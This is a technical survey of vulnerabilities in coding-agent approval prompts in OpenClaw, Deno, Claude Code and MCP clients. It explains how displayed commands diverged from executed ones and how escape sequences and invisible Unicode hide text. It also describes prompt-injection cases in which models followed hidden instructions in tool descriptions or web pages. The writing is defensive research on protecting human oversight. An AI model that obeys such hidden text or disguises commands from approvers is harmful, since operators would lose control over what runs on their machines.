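Wrapper programs start other programs. The standard program `env`, for example, can set environment variables and then run the command that follows it. Wrappers clutter an approval prompt, and OpenClaw removed them from the display.

OSV's *GHSA-rw39-5899-8mxp* (2026) gives a harmless example. The prompt showed `jq --version`, which prints the version number of `jq`, a tool for processing data. The command that ran was `./env sh -c 'jq --version'`. The omission matters because `./env` runs a file called `env` in the current folder, which can contain any program and doesn't have to start `jq`. Leaving out the wrapper would have made little difference with the standard `env`.

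OpenClaw had recognised the wrapper by the last part of its path, so it treated `./env` like the standard `env` program. To exploit this, an attacker had to place a suitable file on the machine or find one there, and then get the agent to propose a command that used it. A project downloaded from a stranger could contain such a file.

The February repair didn't prevent this because it covered only shell scripts followed by further arguments. In the `jq` example nothing follows the script, so OpenClaw still showed the inner command alone. Since version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw has tied each approval to the exact argument list and used the inner command only as a secondary preview, though an operator can still read that preview first.

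A fault earlier in March changed the command to be executed rather than the text shown for approval. OSV's *CVE-2026-29608* (2026) covers a single release, 2026.3.1, which rewrote the argument list in a way that changed the command's meaning. Even if the operator approved text that matched the original request, the rewritten command could run a script that an attacker had left in the working directory. Version 2026.3.2 fixed the fault.

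### Long commands cut short

The last of the five faults is the simplest. When a command was very long, OpenClaw displayed a shortened version and kept the full one for execution. Suppose a display had a limit of 40 characters:

```
Stored:  wc -l january.txt february.txt march.txt; sort names.txt
Shown:   wc -l january.txt february.txt march.txt
```

The first 40 characters form a complete command, so the second command, which prints a list of names in alphabetical order, disappears without leaving an obvious gap. OpenClaw's real limit was presumably much higher, but an attacker can make the harmless part as long as necessary.

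Zed's developers had removed this same truncation from their own prompts. In OpenClaw it was registered as a vulnerability, and OSV's *CVE-2026-53829* (2026) scores it 8.5. The attack is rated easy to carry out, whereas the three faults before it were rated difficult. An attacker needed only a long command, without an oddly named program or special knowledge of shells.

GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026) specifies that an attacker needed authenticated access to exploit the fault. The full advisory, which Miggo reproduces, adds that the practical danger depends on who can request commands and who can approve them. It advises anyone who had not yet upgraded to limit approval rights to trusted operators and to avoid approving unusually long commands. The second precaution is hard to apply because the operator could see only the shortened text and could not tell how long the full command was.

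VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.5.18* credits the reporters cantinagen and Ellahi with the discovery. It classifies the fault as CWE-451, which covers interfaces that misrepresent critical information, while GitLab's entry lists improper access control and incorrect authorization. Sources also classify the wrapper fault differently. OSV's *CVE-2026-32971* (2026) uses CWE-451, while the GitHub advisory lists an interpretation conflict and incorrect authorization.

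### Two routines for one command

All five faults occurred because one routine prepared text for the reader, another prepared the command for execution, and the first discarded something that the second kept. It discarded arguments in two cases, and a space, a wrapper and the end of a long command in the other three.

Most of these simplifications probably had a sensible purpose. `wc -l notes.txt` is easier to read than `sh -c 'wc -l notes.txt'`, and a script of several pages won't fit on a small approval card. The simplified text became dangerous when OpenClaw also treated it as an accurate record of what the operator had approved.

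The agreement check in 2026.2.14 could not prevent this by itself. To compare a text with an argument list, a program first has to convert the list to text, and that conversion can leave out the same arguments as the text being checked. If it converts `[cmd.exe] [/c] [echo] [June] [notes]` to `echo`, and the request also carries the text `echo`, the two match and the check passes.

The maintainers fixed the `cmd.exe` fault by replacing the separate routines, which could diverge, with a shared one that OpenClaw uses to validate a request, match it to an approval and write the audit record. But this works only if the shared routine keeps everything that affects execution. Four days later the maintainers had to repair the trimming fault, in which the rendered text still lost a space. A client avoids this problem if it compares the argument lists directly or uses a text format that represents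 every list differently.

Even a perfect comparison of the approved request with the executed command would not have exposed the truncation, because the two matched. OpenClaw ran the full command from the request, but the operator had seen only part of it before approving.

### Showing everything and rejecting the rest

The most direct repair is to display the full argument list, and OpenClaw's macOS panel now does this, wrapping the command and letting the operator scroll through a long one. The working directory appears below the command, and the operator can open a further panel to see the program's full path. The panel also replaces control codes and invisible characters with visible symbols. To approve a command, the operator has to press Command and Return together or click a button, because Return alone does not approve it.

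The full command is harder to read, especially when it has several wrappers. The preview added in March is a reasonable compromise as long as the exact command appears beside it, though an operator in a hurry may still read only the preview.

Rejecting requests in which the text and arguments disagree stops a requester from attaching a harmless description to a harmful list of arguments, even when nobody is paying attention. The stored plan adds further protection because, once OpenClaw has prepared it, the gateway ignores any replacement command the requester sends.

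The approval record now also covers more than the command. OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026) reports that an approval for one node could work on another. The same command may read or delete different files on a different machine, so the record has to name the node. OSV's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* reports that in versions up to 2026.2.25, a requester could in some setups reuse an approval with different environment variables, which can change how a program behaves even if its arguments stay the same. OpenClaw now stores these variables as part of the approval and in some cases also checks a hash of the program file.

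The folder matters for the same reason, since `npm test` can run a different script in each project. Since OpenClaw 2026.8.1, permission to always run a command has applied only in the folder where the operator gave it. Older permissions without a folder stop working after the upgrade.

The truncation advisory lists the fixed version but doesn't state whether the fix refuses oversized commands or shows them in full. The current macOS panel shows long commands in full. Approval cards and the list of permanent permissions still shorten their previews, but OpenClaw matches requests to permissions using the complete command.

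Shortened previews matter most for scheduled tasks, which OpenClaw calls automations. If an operator chooses to always allow a command from an automation, OpenClaw runs that exact command from then on without asking, so an operator who missed the end of the command in the first prompt would not see another prompt at the next run. By default, the permission lasts until someone revokes it or changes the task.

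Showing the full command is harder on a small screen. According to its list of recent changes, OpenClaw lets users approve commands from an iPhone, an Android phone or an Apple Watch. The watch app could disable approval when the command doesn't fit on the screen, as Claude Code does for recently blocked actions, so that the user reviews the request on a larger device.

### Why the maintainers accepted the reports

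OpenClaw's maintainers could have rejected at least some of these reports. The project's *Security trust model* limits each gateway to one person or a team whose members trust each other. People who might attack one another need separate gateways, and preferably separate machines or user accounts. The maintainers close reports that assume hostile users on a shared gateway, as well as reports of prompt injection that don't get around a policy, a login or a sandbox.

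The attackers in these advisories generally have authenticated access, which makes them trusted operators under that model. Trusted operators can often run commands anyway, so their ability to disguise one may seem unimportant.

The maintainers addressed this objection in the advisory on the trailing space. They repeated that OpenClaw does not support mutually hostile users on one gateway, but judged the finding valid because it "breaks the operator approval boundary itself". By that boundary they meant the match between the command OpenClaw displays for approval and the argument list it runs. Mondoo's *GHSA-ccg8-46r6-9qgj* contains a similar judgement about a related flaw that skipped the prompt altogether, which the maintainers called a real bypass but rated medium because of the trust model.

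Their reasoning holds even for a gateway with one honest user. OpenClaw describes approvals as "guardrails for operator intent", meaning that they help operators run only what they intend to run. An approval can't do this if the prompt shows a different command from the one that will run, even when there is no dispute between users. The requester may also be the agent, and OpenClaw advises users to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model. A manipulated model can propose a misleading command on behalf of someone who has no account on the gateway.

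This standard covers differences between the displayed command and the executed one, but not prompts that are hard to understand. Checkmarx's padding attack on Claude Code might not qualify, since that client printed the whole command. Running commands without a prompt is not a vulnerability under the model, because OpenClaw treats it as the intended default for a single trusted operator.

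## Claude Code, Deno and OpenClaw: terminal control codes that change what is displayed

In OpenClaw's five cases, the client left out or altered part of the command before anyone saw it. A client can also mislead the reader when it sends the complete text, because a terminal prints most characters but treats some sequences, called escape sequences, as instructions. These can recolour, cover or erase text, including text in an approval prompt.

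OpenClaw had a fault of this kind until March 2026. Deno, a program that runs JavaScript and asks the user for permissions in the terminal, had three related faults starting in 2023, and the first fix for one of them introduced the next. Researchers found in 2025 that escape sequences could hide part of a tool's output in Claude Code, though not a command in an approval prompt.

### Text and commands in one stream

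A program sends a terminal both text and the escape sequences that control colour and layout in a single stream of characters. Deno's *Control the terminal with ANSI escape codes* explains that a sequence starts with the escape byte, followed by `[` and a command. For example, `<ESC>[2K` erases the current line, where `<ESC>` stands for the escape byte. The terminal treats a sequence the same way whether the client wrote it or copied it from a file name, a web page or a model's reply.

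Suppose a program that counts notes prints a progress message and then replaces it. It can use a carriage return, written `<CR>` here, which moves the cursor back to the start of the line:

```
Sent to the terminal                   Left on the screen
Counting February<CR>Done              Doneting February
Counting February<CR><ESC>[2KDone      Done
```

In the first version, the new word covers only the first four letters of the old message. In the second, the program erases the line before printing the word, so the screen shows only `Done`. A log file or language model that receives the same characters also gets the earlier message.

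Four families of escape sequence matter most for approval prompts:

| Family | Ordinary use | How it can mislead a reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | Green for a passing test | Text printed afterwards can blend into the background |
| Cursor movement | Progress bars | Text printed afterwards can cover what was there |
| Erasure | Clearing a finished menu | Text already on the screen disappears |
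| Hyperlinks | A short label for a long address | The label can name a different site from the one that opens |

A terminal colour code doesn't change text already on the screen, but it applies to text printed after it until another code resets the colour. If a client prints a tool's name just before a command, a colour set in the name can carry over to the command.

Backspace and carriage return characters can hide text without an escape sequence. According to a table of control characters in BASHing data 2 (2025), a blog about data cleaning, a backspace hides the character before it, and a carriage return can hide everything before it on the line. A filter that checks only for the escape byte misses both.

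### Deno's permission prompt

Deno gives a JavaScript program no access to files or other programs until the user allows it. The user is in much the same position as someone supervising a coding agent, although no language model is involved. A program the user may not trust requests permission and supplies some of the text in the prompt.

The earliest of the three faults let a program hide Deno's permission prompt without altering the prompt's text. According to GitLab's *CVE-2023-22499* (2023), a program with several threads running at once could wait for the prompt to appear, clear the screen and write an unrelated question. The user saw a generic request for confirmation while Deno was asking for permission to read a file. OSV's *JLSEC-2026-100* notes that the trick depended heavily on timing and didn't work on every attempt. Deno's developers fixed the fault in version 1.29.3.

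MITRE's *CVE-2023-28446*, published on March 24, 2023, describes a more reliable method and rates its severity 8.8 out of 10. Deno's prompt names the program that will run and, on the next line, the Deno function that made the request. The requesting program could supply its own text for the function's name, which Deno printed unfiltered. Escape sequences in that text could erase the lines above and write new ones.

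JuliaLang's *Interactive `run` permission prompt spoofing via improper ANSI neutralization*, a copy of the advisory, gives an example in which Deno's prompt showed a request to run `echo`, which only repeats the words it is given, when it should have shown `cat`, which prints the contents of files. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2023-28446 deno* lists the affected versions as 1.8.0 up to, but not including, 1.31.2. Before 1.31.0, the attack worked only if the user had started Deno with a flag for unstable features.

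Deno's developers fixed this by removing escape sequences from the displayed text. This caused the third fault, because the text Deno used to grant permission still contained them. On Linux and macOS, a file name may contain an escape byte, so a file could be called `<ESC>[June.txt`. The first three characters, `<ESC>[J`, form a valid command that erases the rest of the screen. A filter that removes the whole sequence leaves `une.txt`, so the user would approve access to `une.txt` and the program would get access to `<ESC>[June.txt`.

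JuliaLang's *Deno's `deno_runtime` vulnerable to interactive permission prompt spoofing via improper ANSI stripping* describes a more serious version. A program put an incomplete sequence into a file path, and the filter deleted the characters after it as if they belonged to the sequence, including the part of the path that led out of one folder and into another. The prompt showed `/tmp/hellotc/hosts`, an apparently temporary file, but Deno gave access to `/etc/hosts`, a system file that matches network names to addresses.

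The fault affected Deno versions from 1.32.1 up to but not including 1.41.0, according to Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2024-27936 deno*. None of the advisories on the three Deno faults mentions an attack outside research.

On February 19, 2024, Deno switched from removing control characters to displaying them, on the grounds that removing them kept users from seeing the full file name. The prompt now spells out each control character in bold white on red. The June file would appear as `\u{1b}[June.txt`, with the first six characters highlighted.

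Deno's 2025 source code contains several other protections. One of them locks Deno's output while a prompt is on the screen, so the program's other threads can no longer write over the question, as they could in January 2023. The lock covers only Deno's own process, so another program that Deno has already started could still write to the same terminal.

Deno also discards anything typed before the prompt appeared. On Linux and macOS, it keeps discarding input until the keyboard has been quiet for a tenth of a second. Otherwise, a key pressed for another purpose could answer the prompt. Releasebot lists a fix for a Claude Code bug of this kind, in which pressing Enter to send a message accepted an offer to turn on auto mode that had appeared while the user was typing.

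Deno refuses any request longer than 10,240 bytes and warns that the program may be trying to hide a permission check. This limits padding but doesn't prevent it, since a request just under the limit could still take up 103 rows of a terminal 100 columns wide. A program can't use line breaks to fill the screen with blank rows, because a line break is a control character and Deno displays it as `\n` on the same line.

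### Language models that write escape sequences

A coding agent's terminal displays text from a language model, so it matters whether the model can produce the escape byte. In late 2024, the security researcher Leon Derczynski described how models can do so. About a week later, in December, Johann Rehberger built on this in *Terminal DiLLMa*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red.

Rehberger wrote a small program that sent a file or web page to OpenAI's GPT-4o and printed the summary in the terminal. When the page contained injected instructions, the model wrote escape sequences into its summary, which made the terminal change colour, move the cursor, clear the screen and beep. This sometimes took a couple of tries. He later found that models could also read control characters, which made the attack more reliable because the model only had to repeat the ones in the page.

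The effects varied between terminals. Most that he tested removed the final line break from text that a sequence had placed on the clipboard, so that pasting it wouldn't run a command, but some left the line break in. Visual Studio Code's terminal displayed clickable links but asked the user to confirm before opening one. Apple's terminal didn't support such links.

Rehberger's program had no approval prompt, but his work showed that escape sequences can reach a client through the model as well as through outside text that the client prints directly. A misled model can write them into any field it controls, including the description beside a command.

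### Claude Code 0.2.76 and text that only the model could read

In April 2025, the security company Trail of Bits tested whether Claude Code filtered terminal escape sequences from tools it reached through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which agents discover and call external tools. An MCP server, the program that offers the tools, sends the agent a description of each tool and later the tool's output. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) reports that Claude Code 0.2.76 did not filter escape sequences from either.

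In the main demonstration, a tool returned a few routine facts about the developer's computers, along with a sentence in white text that named a server for downloading Python packages. On a white background, the developer saw only a gap. The model read the sentence normally and recommended that server when the developer asked a related question. In a real attack, the attacker would control the server, so the developer could install tampered packages.

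The method depends on the terminal's colours. Trail of Bits left the background at its default, which it describes as white in most terminals. Many developers use a dark background, where the sentence would have been as readable as the rest. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings has to guess the background colour.

The other methods in the post don't have this limitation. A sequence can move the cursor up so that later text covers an instruction. In Trail of Bits' example, that text reports a clean security scan. A sequence can also clear the whole screen, after which the tool in the example prints several blank lines so that the developer assumes a long output has scrolled the window. A third example uses a hyperlink that shows a legitimate address but leads to a different site.

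Trail of Bits hid a tool's output, not a command in an approval prompt, so the test alone doesn't show a display mismatch. If the model had then proposed a command, Claude Code could still have displayed it accurately, and the developer could have refused it. But the developer couldn't see the output that explained the model's behaviour, which is useful when deciding whether to approve an unexpected request.

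A tool's description can matter more than its output because it reaches the model earlier. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025), published eight days before the test of Claude Code, explains that the client gives the model the full description as soon as it connects to the server, before anyone has called the tool. In its example, a description contained an instruction to put an extra command in front of every shell command. The clients that Trail of Bits tested, including Anthropic's Claude Desktop, followed it. An accurate approval prompt would have displayed the extra command, but a developer who couldn't see the text in the description would not have known why the command was there.

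Trail of Bits mentions no attack outside its own research and doesn't record a reply from Anthropic.

Claude Code has changed a great deal since then. It had reached version 2.1.326 by November 17, 2026, according to Releasebot's copy of the release notes. In version 2.1.200, dated July 3, 2026 in a copy of the notes (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*), Anthropic fixed a bug that let control bytes from an agent's output reach the terminal in the agent view, the screen that lists agents working in the background.

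Anthropic has also tightened its handling of links. Until October 30, 2026, setting `FORCE_HYPERLINK` to `false` turned hyperlinks on. A week later, Anthropic changed the Visual Studio Code extension to show certain links in the model's replies, such as those to Claude's sign-in pages, as plain text with the address visible. These links no longer open in the browser.

These changes cover particular screens and links. It is unclear whether Claude Code now filters escape sequences from MCP tool descriptions and output, and the 2025 result is too old to settle the question.

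### Tool titles in OpenClaw's approval prompt

OpenClaw's fault was in the approval prompt itself. OpenClaw supports the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), a standard that connects editors and other programs to a coding agent. Its command-line ACP client displayed a title for each tool call that needed approval. According to OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026), the title could contain escape sequences, which OpenClaw passed on to the terminal. Whoever supplied the title could therefore change what the user saw while deciding whether to approve the call.

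The advisory, also known as CVE-2026-35651, dates from March 29, 2026, and covers versions 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24. Its text gives 2026.3.25 as the first fixed version, but its machine-readable data gives 2026.3.28, so the later version is safer to rely on. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw 2026.2.13 &lt; 2026.3.25* credits KeenSecurityLab with finding the fault and a researcher called Nathan with reporting it. An assessment of April 14 in MITRE's *CVE-2026-35651* (2026) lists no known exploitation.

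The advisory doesn't include an example of an altered prompt. In principle, a title with cursor commands could cover anything the client had already printed, much as the function's name did in Deno. OpenClaw's permission logs also contained these titles, so someone who later read a log in a terminal could be misled too. Opening the log in a text editor that displays control characters would reveal them.

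On version 3.1 of the CVSS scale, Deno's 2023 fault scored 8.8 and OpenClaw's similar fault scored 4.3. Both scores are based on an easy attack that can come over a network, needs no account and requires a user to take part. They differ only in the consequences they include. Deno's score covers everything a program could do once the user had approved it, including reading and changing data, while OpenClaw's covers only a limited change to information, which is roughly what happens on the screen. If an attacker can get a user to approve a harmful command this way, 4.3 is too low, but the advisory doesn't establish how much of the prompt a title could change.

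OpenClaw's maintainers fixed the fault by cleaning each title where it enters the program, so the prompt and the log receive the same text. They also widened the filter to remove every sequence that begins with `<ESC>[`, including those for colour, cursor movement and erasure. The advisory doesn't mention how OpenClaw handles hyperlinks, which start with `<ESC>]`.

### Removal, visible marks and a separate window

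The June file shows what a user would see under different treatments. Its real name is always `<ESC>[June.txt`.

| Treatment | Name on the screen |
| --- | --- |
| None | `une.txt`, after the terminal has erased everything below the cursor |
| Remove the whole sequence | `une.txt` |
| Remove only the escape byte | `[June.txt` |
| Replace the byte with the letters ESC | `ESC[June.txt` |
| Spell out the byte and highlight it, as Deno does | `\u{1b}[June.txt` |

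Removing the whole sequence protects the rest of the screen, but the prompt still shows the wrong name. This matters for a command or a path, as Deno's developers found, but hardly for a tool's title, which OpenClaw doesn't run. A client could avoid the mismatch by also using the cleaned text when it carries out the request, but it would then open `une.txt`, which may not exist or may be a different file. Refusing the request would be safer, since few legitimate file names contain an escape byte.

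Removing control codes also requires a complete list of them. OpenClaw's maintainers had to widen the filter they had before March 2026. In its entry for this type of flaw, CWE-150, MITRE warns against relying only on a search for bad input, because the search is likely to miss something. Besides backspace and the carriage return, there is a second block of 32 control characters, called C1. Some terminals accept one of these as a short form of `<ESC>[`. Deno's current prompt escapes the C1 characters too, as does a logging component in code indexed by Searchfox, a source code search site.

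Removing escape sequences can also remove formatting that developers intended. In April 2024, *Fix ANSI escape codes provided in input from being stripped* (mikaelmello, 2024) reversed a change to a library that other programs use to draw prompts. The library had begun to remove escape sequences, so developers could no longer colour their own questions. It received the developer's colours and any outside text as one string, so it could not remove escape sequences from the outside text alone. Deno avoids the problem by cleaning each outside value separately and then adding its own bold and colour.

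Programs can display control codes as visible characters instead of removing them, so the reader can see where they were. Rehberger recommends caret notation, which shows the escape byte as `^[`, and suggests making it the default for any program that prints a model's output. Trail of Bits later released a wrapper that sits between an agent and an MCP server and can replace the escape byte with the letters ESC. *We built the security layer MCP always needed* explains that the wrapper does this automatically when a user reviews a server's tool descriptions, but that users have to turn it on for ordinary tool output. Because the wrapper replaces the byte before the text reaches the agent, the model and the developer receive the same characters. The hidden sentence about Python packages would still reach the model, but the developer could read it too.

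A plain-text mark can be ambiguous, because a file named `ESC[June.txt` in ordinary characters would look the same as the file with the escape byte. The caret notation is ambiguous in the same way. Deno's highlighting removes the ambiguity because a program can no longer send colour commands through the prompt, so only Deno can produce the white letters on red.

Marking control characters also makes some harmless text harder to read. Tabs and line breaks are control characters, so a prompt that spelled out each one would turn a 20-line script into one long paragraph full of `\n`. A coding agent's client would probably have to let line breaks through and mark all other control characters, which would again let an attacker use blank rows as padding. A developer who sees `\u{1b}` in a command also still has to know that it is a reason to refuse.

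The remaining option is to display the question outside the terminal's text stream. Visual Studio Code does this when it asks for confirmation before opening a link from its terminal, and OpenClaw does it with its approval panel on macOS. Escape sequences that a command prints in the terminal don't affect a separate window, and neither does a thread that clears the screen. A trusted path is stricter because it also prevents the agent from drawing the question or answering it.

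A separate window interrupts people who work entirely from the keyboard, and it shows the question apart from the conversation that explains it. Markdown formatting or a lack of space can still hide part of the command in that window. Many developers also run coding agents on a remote server through a text-only connection, where the client may be unable to open another window, so the approval prompt has to share the terminal with the agent's other output.

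## OpenClaw and the Model Context Protocol: characters that are present but not drawn

A client that filters every terminal control code can still show a misleading command, because Unicode includes characters with no visible shape. In March 2026 OpenClaw's maintainers changed their approval prompts to show many of these characters as codes. In July 2026 a researcher in Berlin described how such characters could hide text in the tool descriptions that users see when they connect an agent to an MCP server. The two cases need separate treatment because the shell that runs OpenClaw's commands handles invisible characters differently from the language model that reads the tool descriptions.

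### Code points, glyphs and bytes

Unicode gives each character a number called a code point, usually written as `U+` followed by hexadecimal digits. The letter `e` is U+0065. A program draws the letter by looking up its glyph, the shape that a font holds for that code point. To store the letter or pass it to another program, it converts the code point to bytes, usually with an encoding called UTF-8, in which `e` takes one byte.

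A character can have bytes without having a glyph. The zero-width space, U+200B, marks a place where a line may break in languages such as Thai, which don't put spaces between words. It takes three bytes and no room on the screen. If someone adds it to the file name `safe.sh`, just before the dot, the name looks the same:

| File name | Code points | Bytes | On the screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
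| Without the zero-width space | 7 | 7 | `safe.sh` |
| With the zero-width space | 8 | 10 | `safe.sh` |

Linux compares file names byte by byte, so these are two different files, and one folder can hold both.

### What the screen, the shell and the model receive

Three groups of characters matter most here:

| Group | Ordinary use | What a screen shows | What a shell receives | What a language model receives |
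| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-width characters | Persian and Indic spelling, combined emoji | Usually nothing | Extra bytes inside a word | Extra characters inside a word |
| Direction controls | Mixing Arabic or Hebrew with English | The nearby text, sometimes in a different order | The text in its stored order, with the controls | The same as the shell |
| Tag block | The flags of England, Scotland and Wales | Nothing, or a flag | Four bytes per character, which spell no letters | Characters that some models can read as letters |

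Despite its name, the zero-width space doesn't separate arguments in Bash. A command to run the longer-named file above has two arguments, `bash` and the ten-byte name, and Bash reports an error if no file has that name. So an attacker needs a suitable file on the machine, as with OpenClaw's trailing-space fault. A project downloaded from a stranger could contain both versions of `safe.sh`, and a developer might inspect one and approve the other.

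Direction controls change the order in which a program displays text. Software can usually work out from the letters whether a passage runs left to right, like English, or right to left, like Arabic. The controls let a writer overrule it. In this example, `<RLO>` stands for U+202E, the right-to-left override:

```
Stored:     wc -l <RLO>txt.enuJ
Displayed:  wc -l June.txt
```

Web pages and chat apps generally apply the reordering, but terminals vary. The shell ignores it, so `wc` looks for a file whose name begins with the control character followed by `txt.enuJ`. A language model also receives the characters in their stored order.

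The tag block runs from U+E0000 to U+E007F. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes it as a mirror of printable ASCII (the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation) that virtually no font draws. The letter `e` (U+0065), for example, has an invisible counterpart at U+E0065. Unicode created the block to label the language of a text, but has since dropped that use. Some of the characters are now used in emoji, such as the flag of Scotland, which consists of a black flag followed by six tag characters.

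A shell does not decode tag characters into ordinary letters. If someone writes `echo` followed by the tag versions of the five letters in "notes", the shell passes 20 bytes to `echo`, which prints them, and the screen shows an empty line. If the program's name is written in tag characters, the shell looks for a program with that invisible name and normally finds none.

If an attacker writes a second command in tag characters, the developer can't see it, but the shell doesn't recognize it as a command either. Another program could decode the characters, though the rest of the command would have to start that program. Zero-width characters and direction controls can disguise which file a command uses, whereas the tag block matters mainly because of language models.

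### Trojan Source

Direction controls were a known security problem for programmers before coding agents became common. In 2021 Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson described Trojan Source, a way of writing source code so that a human reviewer sees something different from what the compiler, the program that translates code into a form a computer can run, processes. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) recounts that most compilers accept direction controls inside comments and strings (quoted text). The compiler processes the code in its stored order, but an editor may display it in a different order. A reviewer could then mistake part of a comment for working code, or the reverse.

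*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* extends the danger to approval prompts, warning that an operator who approves a prompt for `sudo`, which runs another command with administrator rights, may approve something other than the displayed command. This is possible in principle, but a shell accepts direction controls almost anywhere, whereas a compiler usually rejects them outside comments and strings. The shell treats a control as part of the surrounding word, so one inside a program's name usually makes the command fail. Shells and compilers are more alike in how they handle comments and quoted text.

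### OpenClaw's change to approval prompts

Until March 2026, OpenClaw copied invisible characters from commands into its approval prompts unchanged. An operator could see a familiar file name and approve a command that used a different file. The OpenClaw (2026) release notes list the fix in version 2026.3.12, under change number 43687 and advisory GHSA-pcqg-f7rg-xfvv, and credit EkiXu and vincentkoc. They don't list which earlier versions the bug affected, and they mention no attack outside research.

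The code is in OpenClaw's *Security*, a copy of commit 2504cb6a1e, the set of edits that made the change. It includes a harmless test with the same file name as above. Here `<U+200B>` stands for the zero-width space:

```
Command that runs:  bash safe<U+200B>.sh
Prompt before:      bash safe.sh
Prompt after:       bash safe\u{200B}.sh
```

The test checks that the prompt contains the code and that the plan stored for the node still contains the original character. OpenClaw therefore changes what the operator reads without changing what runs. It does the same in the shorter command preview and in approval requests it forwards to chat apps, where an operator can answer by message.

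OpenClaw had already begun tying approvals to the exact argument list. That could not expose a zero-width space or a truncated command, because the approved and executed lists matched in both cases.

The March code looks for one Unicode category, called "format". This category includes the zero-width space and joiners, the direction controls, and the tag characters, but some other characters that are invisible or easy to miss fall outside it:

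- Variation selectors choose between versions of a character, such as a plain and a coloured heart.
- The Hangul filler is a blank character for Korean text that Unicode classes as a letter.
- The no-break space looks like an ordinary space, but Bash doesn't split arguments at it. With one between `June` and `notes.txt`, `wc` reads a single file, although the prompt looks like a request for two.

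The escape byte is in the "control" category, so the escape sequences that OSV lists in tool titles needed a separate fix later in March.

Like plain-text marks for the escape byte, these codes can be ambiguous. The March function doesn't mark backslashes already in the command, so a file name containing the eight visible characters `\u{200B}` looks the same as one containing a zero-width space. Deno's highlighting may not be an option for OpenClaw, which also sends its prompts through chat apps.

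Version 2026.3.12 also fixed a check that looks for disguised commands. The check could miss a suspicious command if it contained zero-width characters or the wide Latin letters used in East Asian text. OpenClaw now removes the invisible characters and converts the wide letters to ordinary ones before it runs the check. Removing characters makes sense here because OpenClaw uses the cleaned text only to look for warning signs.

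A month earlier, OpenClaw's maintainers had disclosed a problem with invisible characters that didn't involve approval. According to OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026), OpenClaw copied the name of the current folder into the model's instructions without cleaning it. A folder name with line breaks, zero-width characters or direction controls could disrupt the layout of those instructions and add an attacker's own. The advisory rates the severity 8.6 out of 10. Displaying commands more clearly wouldn't have helped, since the folder name reached the model before the model had proposed a command.

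### Tool descriptions in MCP

MCP creates a similar opening for hidden text. When a user connects a server, the client may show the server's tool names and descriptions and ask for approval once. After that, the client sends the descriptions to the model on every turn. The protocol does not require the description on the screen to match the one the model receives.

*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, posted July 7, 2026) examines what could pass through that gap. A malicious server and a test client exchanged real MCP messages, and Rashidi tried eight techniques that placed an attacker's text or settings in five parts of the exchange. The tag-block technique used the visible description "Formats code neatly." followed by an instruction in tag characters.

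For each technique, the client recorded whether the attacker's content reached the text that an agent would give its model, whether it passed a keyword filter, and whether it was missing from a simulated approval view. It also recorded whether the protocol forced the user to approve again. All eight reached the model's text, and none led to a second approval. The other two results varied:

| Where the attacker's content was | Techniques | Passed the filter | Missing from the simulated view |
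| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool description | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Input format | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tool name | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Error message | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Description changed after approval | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The filter flagged a text only if it contained both a commanding phrase, such as "you must", and a sensitive term, such as "password". It flagged none of the 25 harmless descriptions that Rashidi wrote as a comparison. The tag-block technique got past the filter because the hidden instruction contained no ordinary letters to match. It was the only technique that passed the filter and also kept the instruction out of the approval view.

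Rashidi's experiment simulated the approval view without human reviewers. A program deleted invisible characters from the description and then checked whether the attacker's text was gone. The tag-block technique was bound to succeed in that test. The claim about real approval views rests on Rashidi's argument that mainstream terminals, chat programs and editors have no glyphs for tag characters. That is plausible, but Rashidi didn't test a shipping client, and a client that marked these characters would give a different result.

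Rashidi repeated the tests with three Python libraries for building MCP servers. Eight techniques with four observations each gave 32 results, all of which agreed across the libraries. Rashidi takes this as evidence of a weakness in the protocol and attributes the libraries to three separate engineering teams. But two of the libraries belong to the same official software kit, and the third uses that kit's message formats. The filter and the simulated view also ran in the client, so they would give the same results whenever a library passed the text on unaltered. The agreement shows that these libraries don't remove tag characters, but it isn't evidence about how clients display them.

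The zero-out-of-eight result on repeated approval is narrower than it sounds, because only one technique changed a tool after the user had approved it. In that technique, the server first gave an accurate description of a file-listing tool, then added an instruction to the description the next time the client asked for it. An MCP server can announce that its tools have changed, but this only prompts the client to refresh its list. Rashidi proposes that the client store a hash, a short fingerprint, of each approved description and ask the user to approve the tool again if the hash changes. This would catch the altered description but not tag characters that were there from the start, since the hash would never change.

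These results don't show that tag characters can disguise a command in an approval prompt. The user in Rashidi's tests approves a source of tools rather than individual actions. If hidden text later led the model to propose a shell command, the command would have to be in ordinary letters for the shell to run it. As with the white text in Trail of Bits' test of Claude Code, the developer would see the command but not the reason the model proposed it.

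### Whether models follow the hidden text

Rashidi measured whether hidden text would reach a model but did not measure what the model would do with it. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* reports that, since 2024, security researchers have documented several leading models reading tag characters as ordinary text and following instructions written in them. Johann Rehberger, who had also studied escape sequences in model output, called the technique of hiding text in these characters ASCII smuggling.

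How often this happens depends heavily on the setting. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic trivia questions that each contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Some instructions used tag characters, and others used a code built from two zero-width characters. A 12-character instruction took 12 tag characters or 96 zero-width ones. The models gave 8,308 answers, some with a tool for running Python code and some without.

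No model followed the instruction more than 1.1% of the time when it had neither the tool nor a hint that hidden text was present. With the tool but no hint, models followed it 0 to 11% of the time. With the tool and a full explanation of the encoding, the rate rose to 98 to 100% in the most susceptible combinations. Models that complied had typically written a short program to decode the characters.

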